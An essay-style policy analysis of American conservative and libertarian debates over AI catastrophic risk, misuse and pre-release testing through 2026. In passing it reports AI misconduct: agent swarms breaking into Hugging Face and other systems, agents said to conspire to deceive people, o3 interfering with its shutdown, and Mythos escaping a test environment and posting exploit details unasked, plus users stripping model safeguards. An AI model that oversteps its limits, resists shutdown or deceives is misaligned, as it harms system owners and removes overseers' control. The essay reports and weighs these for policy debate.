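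Like Wildavsky's preference for resilience, Cochrane's rule works better for lost jobs than for a disaster that people might not survive. The Law & Liberty essay is more careful on this point. It grants that a remote danger to our grandchildren matters as much as a near one to ourselves, and that existing law has no way to deal with an AI that escapes human control. It recommends waiting because regulators will know more about the danger when it is closer. That was a reasonable argument in 2023. Anyone who accepts it must also reconsider once well-informed people say the danger is close, as Christiano now does.

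Adam Thierer has been more concerned with the remedy. His June 2023 study for R Street, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, argues that bans and pauses are futile because countries will not give up a capability their adversaries are building. He also warned that a worldwide regulator strong enough to enforce a ban would need powers of surveillance and coercion that are frightening in themselves. He preferred constant communication among governments and developers, professional norms, and an American military that keeps up with its rivals.

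Ball shares the fear, writing in 2024 that the only remotely plausible doom scenario was one in which a central institution, shielded from the market, kept powerful AI to itself and left everyone else unable to fight back. He has since added a constitutional objection: he argues that choosing a model's values is expression protected by the First Amendment, so government may not decide what counts as alignment.

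Evidence that AI is dangerous won't refute Thierer, since he can grant the danger and still expect regulators to fail. But he wrote mainly against bans, pauses and global agencies. His reasons are much weaker against modest domestic measures such as safety tests or incident reports, which don't require China's consent or a surveillance state.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor and adjunct fellow at Cato, sides with neither those who want AI deployed as fast as possible nor those who fear doom. In Frazier (2026), *The End of the AI Binary*, he calls the contest between them "a false choice". He wants Congress to build up the government's ability to test models and to attach expiry dates to any laws it passes. But he was moved by the danger of criminals using new models to attack hospitals and banks, and he describes some of the safety camp's other concerns as hypothetical so far. His essay came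 out in May 2026, and by August he might no longer have called those concerns hypothetical.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the attack as one of a series of hacks that showed AI agents can conspire to deceive people. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it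 found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

The recent incidents are good evidence that agents may pursue a task in ways nobody wanted. They are much weaker evidence about whether people could recover from a determined takeover, because people discovered these intrusions and the agents gained no lasting power. A skeptic can also blame human error for the faulty connection. Christiano takes the incidents as a sign that agents trained for reward may undermine human control in practice, which had been a theoretical worry.

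Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more alarmed. In an essay published on September 12, he called for slower development and worried that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. He wrote that no amount of "American competitive pressure" should justify recklessness, and asked the government to help with international coordination.

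The free-market writer James Broughel presumed that early signs of danger would appear, and over the summer they did. His preference for resilience therefore looks more reasonable than it did in 2023, but anyone who relied on his presumption now has a reason to support finding out what went wrong and fixing it.

Ball promised in 2024 to change his mind if he saw convincing evidence, and part of his case has since changed. He wrote that year that language models could not develop detailed plans and carry them out. By the spring of 2026 he no longer relied on that weakness, and argued that even a superhuman planner would fail. A commenter on *What if superintelligence is just weak* quotes him as saying more recently that alignment "may become a more central issue for me again", depending on how well it works in widely deployed systems that are smarter than people. These shifts came from the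 general progress of AI, and his main arguments against takeover predate the attack on Hugging Face.

The tech right responded to the September warnings by questioning the motives behind them. Sacks had already described alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Zachary Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that, as the warnings spread, Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

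### The "hoax" dispute

President Trump went further on September 14, calling the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity "a HOAX" in social media posts quoted by ABC News. He compared it to warnings about climate change and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an on-stage interview in Los Angeles and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him.

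Trump supported the charge by asking when in the history of business the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible for technology, attributed the calls for regulation to "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted government to lock in their dominance and keep out competitors. Senator Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses that asked for regulation had always wanted no competition.

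Trump's argument and Cruz's are inconsistent. If strong regulation would bankrupt the AI companies, they can't be seeking it to get rich, and if it would entrench them, their reason for asking is clear. Cruz explains their motive more plausibly, and the history of regulatory capture is a good reason to take his explanation seriously when a company proposes a particular rule. But a motive for saying something isn't evidence that it is false, and the break-ins happened regardless of what Amodei hopes to gain from them. Scott's other remark, that a person with a family shouldn't build something that will kill them, is closer to the safety camp's position than he may have intended.

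Trump himself was not consistent. He claimed credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests he thought the company could do harm. Fifteen days later, he signed the voluntary safety accord with the AI companies.

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers broke with President Trump and told the news network MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax." Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called the president's stance "the least popular position in America". Representatives Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, who seldom oppose him, also disagreed on the record.

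A dozen or so is a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and "taking the risks seriously" can mean almost anything from fraud to extinction. Among those quoted, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana came closest to the argument about control, covering its premises about goals and correction. He spoke of a "Terminator risk" that AI systems could become something like an independent species that does not share human values and no longer works for people.

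Speaker Johnson tried to narrow the disagreement by saying that the president was only denying that everybody would be dead in ten years. He added that voters should be wary of a catastrophe that appeared 49 days before an election. On that reading, Trump was rejecting a claim that few of the people he was answering believe. The Anthropic researcher whose warning had caused much of the stir put the chance of extinction within a decade at about 10 percent, and someone can expect to survive and still find that risk intolerable.

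Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own future security products, and he opposed slowing down while China did not. But he also wanted the companies to put their engineering effort into safety, which suggests he didn't think the danger was invented. Congress was in no position to act on this that month, because the House had gone home until after the midterm elections after passing a bill about the cost of electricity for data centers.

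## Why does misuse persuade more of them?

President Trump called AI takeover a hoax in September 2026, but by then his advisers had worried for months that criminals or foreign governments would use AI to attack banks and power grids. Many free-market and conservative writers also find misuse more plausible than takeover, because they doubt that AI will pursue goals of its own but already believe that some people are malicious.

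Misuse fits principles these writers already hold. An attack on a hospital's computers has a culprit, and breaking in is an overt act of aggression even under Rothbard's strict rule. Protecting citizens from attack is also the one job that nearly every libertarian who accepts a state would give it. And a reader has to accept only that the tool is powerful and that the damage could be hard to undo, without also believing that training could give a machine mistaken goals or that the machine would resist correction.

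Misuse also gives libertarians a reason to leave the developer alone, since the attacker is the one who did wrong. It has therefore convinced many of them that AI is dangerous, but not that government should regulate the companies that build it.

### Mythos and the spring of 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company kept the model from general release and gave it to a group of large technology firms, a bank and more than 40 other organizations so they could repair their software first.

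The British government also tested the model. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos gained full control of it in three of ten attempts. However, the network had no active defenders and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. Mythos also got stuck in a simulation of an industrial control system. A later version completed that simulation in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

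Washington reacted quickly. *The Mythos Breakthrough*, from the center-right American Action Forum, describes an urgent meeting of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the heads of the largest banks. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that threats to the systems banks use to send money helped set off Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worries about AI. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that future models should be released only after they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that officials were talking much more about immediate national security risks than about existential danger.

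The administration split over the remedy. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes one faction, which included Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, that saw a national security emergency. David Sacks and his allies in venture capital saw a competitive asset that needed protection from regulators. Sacks expected Chinese and other models to have advanced hacking skills within six months, so he wanted to harden American systems and leave American companies alone. In May, Trump canceled a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, and in June he signed one that kept pre-release review voluntary.

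Kevin Frazier overstated the British results when he wrote that they showed an unsophisticated attacker could carry out extensive cyberattacks. The institute claimed only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) offers better support for Frazier's point, describing a real hacker of questionable skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two commercial models, both older than Mythos.

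### Dean Ball's four reasons

The fullest right-of-center case for acting on misuse is Ball's, published in Hyperdimensional in May 2026. Ball had helped draft the 2025 AI Action Plan, and he moved to OpenAI in July 2026, as Dina (2026) had reported he would in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*. He gives four reasons for government to manage catastrophic risks: the harm would be grave, defense is a large part of why states exist, markets give companies too little incentive to prevent such harm, and the state will step in whether or not anyone wants it to.

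The severity of a catastrophe is a reason to act only if the catastrophe is reasonably likely and the action would help. Ball's example is a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage. Anthropic puts the cost of all the world's cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, so the attack would do about as much damage as ten years of cybercrime. Mythos made an attack on that scale more plausible, but the tests didn't show that anyone could carry it out.

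The appeal to defense is harder for a libertarian to resist, because even Nozick's minimal state protects people from force. But it doesn't settle how the state should protect them. A skeptic could say that government should start with its own computers. Frazier cites a 2025 report in which the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Navy had made "minimal progress" in fixing its weaknesses. But he also cites an estimate that private owners hold 50 to 85 percent of critical infrastructure, depending on the sector, so if government guarded only its own networks, most of the country's hospitals and power plants would remain exposed.

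Ball's point about markets relies on the libertarians' own economics. The damage in his example would be more than six times what Anthropic was then worth, so the company could not pay for it and has too little reason to spend money preventing it. One of his readers replied that investors and insurers already reward companies with a reputation for safety. The Mythos episode partly supports that reader, since no law made Anthropic hold the model back. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was widely available that spring, and the British institute found that it might be even better at hacking, according to the legal magazine Lawfare. Holding back one company's model does little to protect the public if a rival sells a comparable one.

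Ball thinks his last reason may be the most important. He expects national-security officials to try to keep frontier AI for themselves once they understand what it can do, an outcome he calls "the ultimate dystopia to avoid". He says that libertarians have mostly responded by denying that the risks exist, and that this can only delay things a little. He would rather they help define and limit the state's role now. He borrows a phrase from Tyler Cowen, who wants "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that give governments some control but not too much.

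This prediction soon came true. The order that Trump signed on June 2 disclaimed any mandatory licensing, an apparent win for opponents of regulation, but the government could still shut down a product by other means. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and both went down worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*.

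It is less clear whether Ball's remedy would prevent this. Sacks worried that even voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory, and a private body standing between the state and the AI companies could become another means of control. Londono warned that an administration that abandoned its light touch because of one capable model would probably regulate the next ones even more harshly. He may be right, but if each model is more dangerous than the last, stricter rules are not necessarily a sign of panic. Ball's prediction is also a tactical argument. Someone who thought the catastrophes were imaginary could fully accept it, and it would give him no reason to think state involvement was right.

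### Information, defenders and the criminal law

Skeptics often argue that AI adds little to what a determined attacker can already learn. A reader of Hyperdimensional told Ball that the supposed danger was just risky information made slightly easier to access, and that controlling AI meant controlling information by proxy.

The best evidence for this view comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5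 of the 76 without it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

AI may still have helped people in the trial. Those with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and a pooled analysis suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

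The trial also doesn't show what later models would do. The participants used models that are now more than a year old, and many struggled to get accurate answers. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people are getting better at using them. The results don't cover trained biologists, or AI connected to automated laboratory equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. However, they gave participants a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

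The claim that the information is already out there applies much less well to hacking. Nobody had published the OpenBSD flaw in 27 years, so Mythos produced new knowledge by finding it. A writer in Lawfare expects the same to happen in biology, because models that get better at research also become more useful to people designing weapons. Progress there may be slower, since a hacker can test an idea on a computer in seconds while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

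Skeptics have a stronger argument when they say that AI helps defenders too. Anthropic agrees, and its partners used Mythos to find and fix flaws, but fixes take time. In *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity*, a podcast from the American Enterprise Institute, Tews (2026) introduced the subject by saying that AI can find and exploit flaws faster than companies can patch them. Many operators of critical infrastructure also run old systems that their makers no longer patch. A head start for defenders, like the one Anthropic arranged, is therefore very valuable. Defenders are worse off in biology, because nobody can quickly patch a human body.

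The remaining argument is that criminal law already covers the attacker. The draft order that Trump canceled in May would have directed the attorney general to enforce the federal anti-hacking statute against people who use AI to break into computers. Görgen finds it striking that users would have faced prosecution while companies' cooperation would have been voluntary. A follower of Rothbard would see nothing odd in that, since the user is the aggressor. But prosecution deters people who expect to be caught and care what happens to them. It does little to deter a foreign intelligence service or a terrorist who is willing to die, and it comes too late for the victims of an attack that kills a million people.

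### Open-weight models

Liberty and the fear of misuse conflict most sharply over open-weight models. To a libertarian, publishing a model's weights looks much like publishing a book, and a person who runs a model on his own computer needs nobody's permission. But the developer cannot recall the weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can bypass the safeguards built into them.

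The dispute grew heated in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best public models from early that year. Ball responded that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", because free models discourage companies from investing in better ones. He added that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* noted that Ball personally supports open models but now works at OpenAI, which competes with them.

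Stout (2026) answered him in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, published on the free-market blog Truth on the Market. Linux, the free operating system, copied many functions of Windows and macOS, and companies built Android and much of the cloud-computing business on top of it. Private contributors supplied this public good without the state taking over. Stout argued that free models are little threat to investment if customers will pay extra for the best ones, and that any threat that remains if they won't is ordinary competition. This is a good answer to the charge of communism, but it doesn't address misuse.

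For misuse, Stout would rely on the companies that sell access to models over the internet, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use and so can catch abuse early. He also wants open models to be available to defenders, because a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices. His proposal leaves a large gap, since no company monitors a model that someone downloads and runs at home. Stout could reply that the companies often miss abuse too. Uren's hacker ran more than 1,000 sessions on the two commercial models, which flagged only ten violations between them, partly because an attack looks much like a legitimate security test. Still, a company can improve its monitoring and cut off a customer, which the publisher of an open model cannot do.

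R Street argues that restricting a model does not contain its capabilities. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, two security firms got comparable results by running older open-weight models on the same software. Their task was easier because Anthropic had already shown that the software contained serious flaws. R Street acknowledges that openness carries risks, and reports that hackers on Russian-language sites discussed how to strip the safety controls from another Chinese model, GLM 5.2. It favors voluntary federal guidelines and better ways to validate open models.

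The strongest argument against a ban is that it would bind law-abiding American developers while attackers downloaded Chinese models instead. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks took the Chinese model as proof that America should keep to permissionless innovation and deal with risks "in a targeted way". It also notes that American regulators cannot directly control what a Chinese company releases. Uren, a cybersecurity writer outside these traditions, likewise calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and would put the effort into securing computers.

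These arguments work well against a permanent ban but less well against a delay. If open models trail the best closed ones by several months, holding back the weights of the most capable American models gives defenders those months to make repairs. The case for testing a model before anyone publishes its weights is even stronger in biology, and Broughel's exception for software that makes dangerous pathogens easy to produce would cover it.

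The industry has pressed for openness. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported on an open letter in which companies warned policymakers that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems. Nvidia has an obvious interest in openness because it sells the chips that people need to run their own models. By November the administration was considering a milder step, requiring American companies to disclose publicly when they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Disclosure might make businesses less dependent on China, but criminals running downloaded models would not comply.

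## Why do populist and religious conservatives want to slow or stop AI?

Populist and religious conservatives object to AI on broader grounds than other groups on the American right, and most of their objections have little to do with catastrophe. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, objects to what AI does to workers, children and the balance of power between citizens and technology companies, and he would still object if engineers could guarantee that no model would ever escape its operators or help a terrorist. Others in the group do fear catastrophe. Members of the group often sign the same letters for different reasons, so a signature alone doesn't reliably show what someone thinks AI will do.

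### Human limits

Senator Josh Hawley made the fullest moral case in his speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He began with Gilgamesh, the king of Mesopotamian legend who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. He took the story to mean that people's dignity is bound up with their frailty. He accused Silicon Valley's leaders of transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of body and mind, including death. He argued that people who despise those limits will come to despise anyone who lives by physical labor, such as a farmer or a construction worker. He concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," in a passage reprinted in his office's *ICYMI* (2025).

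In Hawley's worst case, the technology works as its makers hope, so his argument is not about catastrophic risk. It would apply just as strongly to a perfectly obedient superintelligence that cured aging.

A writer in The American Conservative replied that month that transhumanism is a fringe notion and a silly choice for conservatism's main enemy. Hawley had partly anticipated this by claiming that AI serves transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe." But if the builders' beliefs don't matter, his argument has to rest on AI's effects, which he describes as lost jobs and concentrated power. WORLD, an evangelical magazine, noted in its account of the conference that a person can denounce an ideology or a business model without denouncing the technology.

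Pope Leo XIV's teaching is compatible with that distinction. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had defended workers in response to the Industrial Revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labor. That November, in a message to a conference of AI developers, he said technological innovation could be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation." On this view, developers have heavy moral duties, but making powerful machines is not wrong in itself.

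Neither man's premise determines which limits people should respect. Hawley doesn't object to medicine, which also fights frailty. A believer needs a further reason to accept a cancer drug but reject a machine that discovers many such drugs.

### Power and work

Hawley described the last 20 years of consumer technology as a transfer of power "from us to them." Smartphones and social media let a few companies record what people do and decide what they see, and he expects AI to make the same companies more powerful. His remedies include letting people sue companies that use their data without permission and having the government inspect all frontier AI systems.

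Concentrated power can be an existential risk. If a small group used AI to rule permanently, humanity would lose control of its future even if every machine obeyed its owner. Hawley comes close to this argument when he says that transhumanists want to rule in the common man's place "forever." But his evidence is about targeted advertising and addictive apps, which show that technology companies are powerful without showing that their power would be permanent. Many libertarians share his fear of concentrated power, though Dean Ball's worst case is the state keeping the best AI to itself, while Hawley is thinking of Meta and Google.

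Hawley warned about job losses, citing the country's 3.5 million truckers and one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could be gone within five years. He wants to reserve most jobs for humans and would let only humans drive cars and trucks, sign contracts or advise on critical medical treatment.

Truckers earn some $200 billion a year at a typical wage of about $57,000, so replacing them all would cost them $2 trillion in a decade if they found no other work, a sum large enough to look catastrophic. But most of that money would go to shippers and their customers as savings, whereas a cyberattack that did $2 trillion in damage would destroy wealth. Hawley would not accept this accounting, because he thinks a man without work can't support a family and is not free. That is a serious moral claim and a good reason for those who hold it to slow AI down, but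 it is different from the claim that AI might kill people on a vast scale.

He also called protecting children the "lodestar" for any guardrails, citing internal Meta documents that permitted its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and a case in which ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to kill himself. He did not argue in the speech that AI might escape human control. His later bills go further, and one would have the government test frontier models for that danger.

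### Fear of losing control

The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez made the argument about control directly in a 2025 open letter to President Trump. They supported AI tools that cure diseases but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control," according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration, and Moore had served on Trump's evangelical advisory board.

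Their line between tools and autonomous machines is appealing because it would let the country keep most of AI's benefits, but it is hard to draw. The Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 were doing a tool's job, a security test that Anthropic had assigned. A rule against autonomous machines would have to define how much independence a useful agent may have, and companies are selling agents because the agents need little supervision.

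Moore also signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck among the initial signatories, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) describes Bannon's support as a sign of growing unease on the populist right.

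The preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost dignity to human extinction, and a person could sign because of any of them. Bannon has separately called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind," according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*, so he was probably concerned about more than jobs.

The demand for public consent suits populists because it would bind developers even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe. The demand for scientific consensus suits them less, since it gives experts a veto, and populists have spent years arguing that experts have too much power. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," calling it a requirement for adequate safety measures. A libertarian could reasonably suspect that it would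 amount to a moratorium, because scientists disagree so much about AI that they may not reach a consensus for decades.

By September 2026, populists could point to actual break-ins by AI systems. On September 9, Joe Allen, who has long covered transhumanism for Bannon's *War Room*, debated Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the defense software company Palantir. *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) describes the audience as "a hard-right crowd." Allen called data centers incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and invaded other companies. As the article's title indicates, Lonsdale's side lost.

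Allen's comparison presents an abstract worry about alignment as a border crossing, which his audience already had strong feelings about. It is fair in that the agents entered systems without their owners' consent. But it is misleading because immigrants decide to leave home, whereas AI companies had built these agents, given them their tasks and, in Anthropic's cases, connected them to the internet by mistake. The comparison also suggests that somebody could send the intruders back, but a model that copied itself to other computers would be much harder to remove than a person.

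### The letter from Trump's allies

In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's supporters signed a letter asking him for an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before release. Humans First organized the letter, and the signatories included Bannon, around three dozen church leaders, and the group's chairwoman, Amy Kremer, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

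The signatories' stated reasons were mostly about misuse. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes them on systems that can, or soon will, help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They wanted government to treat such systems as seriously as nuclear materials and aircraft. They also complained of "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes them as writing that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves."

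They wrote that America should lead the world in AI, and they did not ask Trump to stop it. Under their proposal, a company could release a model that passed the tests. Bannon has therefore endorsed two quite different policies within eight months: a prohibition on superintelligence and an approval process for whatever companies build next. The two are compatible, but someone could support the approval process without supporting the prohibition.

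Skeptics in the White House could question how far the letter represented Trump's base. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute as a signatory. The institute had campaigned for AI regulation for years, and its involvement suggests that the safety movement helped shape what the pastors asked for, though it doesn't make them insincere. On May 21, days after receiving the letter, Trump called off the much milder voluntary order his staff had prepared.

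### Who would hold the power to stop it?

Free-market writers reply that stopping AI would require the kind of state that conservatives oppose. To enforce a prohibition on superintelligence, officials would need to know who owns large numbers of advanced chips and what those chips are being used to compute. As researchers find ways to train capable models with less hardware, officials would have to monitor smaller and smaller computer systems. They would also need a way to punish violators abroad.

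An approval process for a handful of American companies requires much less surveillance, but public choice economists would object that officials could abuse it. The signatories asked for an executive order, so the president's appointees would hold the power to approve models. Trump's successors would inherit that power and the temptation, which the Cato Institute warned of, to punish disfavored companies. Opponents can also use the signatories' own comparisons against them. Free-market economists have long blamed nuclear licensing for making reactors so expensive that the country burned more coal, and lost more people to air pollution, than it would have otherwise.

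Thayer best answers the charge that restricting AI is unconservative. He writes that conservatives have traditionally passed laws to protect what they value, including the family, workers' wages and national security, and that every working market already depends on antitrust and consumer protection law. He thinks government waited to act on social media until a few companies had entrenched their power and the harm was nearly irreversible, which implies that refusing to act is also a choice about who will hold power.

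Thayer's account of conservatism is more persuasive than his evidence about AI. He writes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei sees a 25 percent chance that AI "destroys humanity," but Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly," which is broader. Thayer also reports that OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down when ordered to. In tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when its instructions explicitly told it to allow one. He cites Claude Mythos's escape from a sealed test environment without mentioning that testers had told it to try. His best evidence is that Mythos then posted details of its exploit on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

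His remedies don't fit this evidence very well. The targeted rules he wants might have curbed the harms of social media, but they would do little to contain a model that was trying to escape. His examples, taken at face value, support a policy closer to Bannon's.

The American Conservative's *The Right Needs AI Realism* seeks a middle position, arguing that private companies should have no veto over the government but that the government should not absorb every frontier model without limits. It rejects both a "safety bureaucracy" and the idea that markets alone can answer civilizational questions. The article describes both sides' worries accurately, but it leaves open who would decide whether a particular dangerous model may be released.

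### The China objection

National-security conservatives and party leaders object that China will take the lead if America slows down. Jodey Arrington, a Republican congressman from Texas, used this argument at a festival in September 2026 when he said the country should err on the side of innovation (Foxhall and Dey, 2026, *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*). A former chief executive of the job site Indeed called the argument false. House Speaker Mike Johnson also warned that halting AI would endanger national security (Talk Radio 1190, 2026, *AI Debate Rages In Both Parties*). *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (Whitley, 2026) makes the commercial case that rules written in a panic help America's competitors.

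In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, Nicastro (2026) calls "beat China" the master rationale that the White House and its allies settled on that month. Around the same time, Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington.

Populists have answered that beating China doesn't justify every sacrifice. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told the 2025 conference that people who argue for racing China are asking Americans to give up a happier future for their children. This is a fair reply if racing would mean lost jobs or weaker families, since a country can reasonably accept slower growth to prevent that. It is less convincing if falling behind would let the Chinese Communist Party coerce the United States, because American workers and families would suffer from that too.

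The China objection is weakest against the fear of losing control. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a country gains nothing by building one first, and an American system that escaped would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. But by the same reasoning, an American ban would not protect Americans unless China also stopped, so anyone who supports a ban out of this fear needs an agreement with Beijing. After meeting Xi Jinping in May 2026, Trump said that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails." This shows that the two governments can discuss the subject, but it falls far short of a treaty that inspectors could verify.

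### Republican voters and the midterms

Polls suggest that ordinary Republicans are more cautious about AI than the White House is. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults whether government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. Among Republicans, 79 percent said yes, compared with 88 percent of Democrats. That June, the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half of Republicans were more concerned than excited, nearly the same share as among Democrats.

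Neither question measures fear of catastrophe. Pew asked about daily life. Gallup combined safety with data security, so a person worried about stolen credit card numbers would give the same answer as one worried about extinction.

A Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, released in May 2026, came closer. It found that 79 percent favored government safety tests before release and 87 percent favored letting government block models that pose a national security threat, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The 87 percent figure is less informative, because few voters of any party would want a company to release a model described to them as a national security threat. The institute also has a stake in the result. When its national poll of October 2025 found that only 5 percent of Americans supported unregulated development,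 its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence." That doesn't follow, since someone can want both regulation and an American victory in the race.

Donors have funded both sides in the midterms. Leading the Future, which Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz helped fund, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favored light federal rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, is one of the group's leaders.

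Leading the Future's three defeats in November show that the industry's money could not guarantee victory. But three races are too few to show what voters think of AI, and the candidates, the economy and Trump also affected each result.

Fights over data centers are an even worse measure of how much people fear catastrophe. *Hawley Op-Ed* (Hawley 2026) opens with hundreds of residents of Festus, Missouri, packing a high school gymnasium for a city meeting. In Utah, critics of a proposed 40,000-acre data center and energy project have asked who will oversee its water use. People with such concerns would object just as much if the buildings ran only ordinary software. And people who fear superintelligence gain nothing when a town turns a data center away and the developer builds it in the next county.

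## Should government test or approve models before release?

In a May 2026 letter, Trump supporters asked him to require government approval of potentially dangerous models. Under such a system, which critics usually call licensing, a developer may not release a model until an official agrees. Pre-release review can be much milder, with officials examining the model but the developer free to release it whatever they find. Nearly all free-market writers reject licensing, but they disagree more about review because some of them expect it to turn into licensing.

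### The case against licensing

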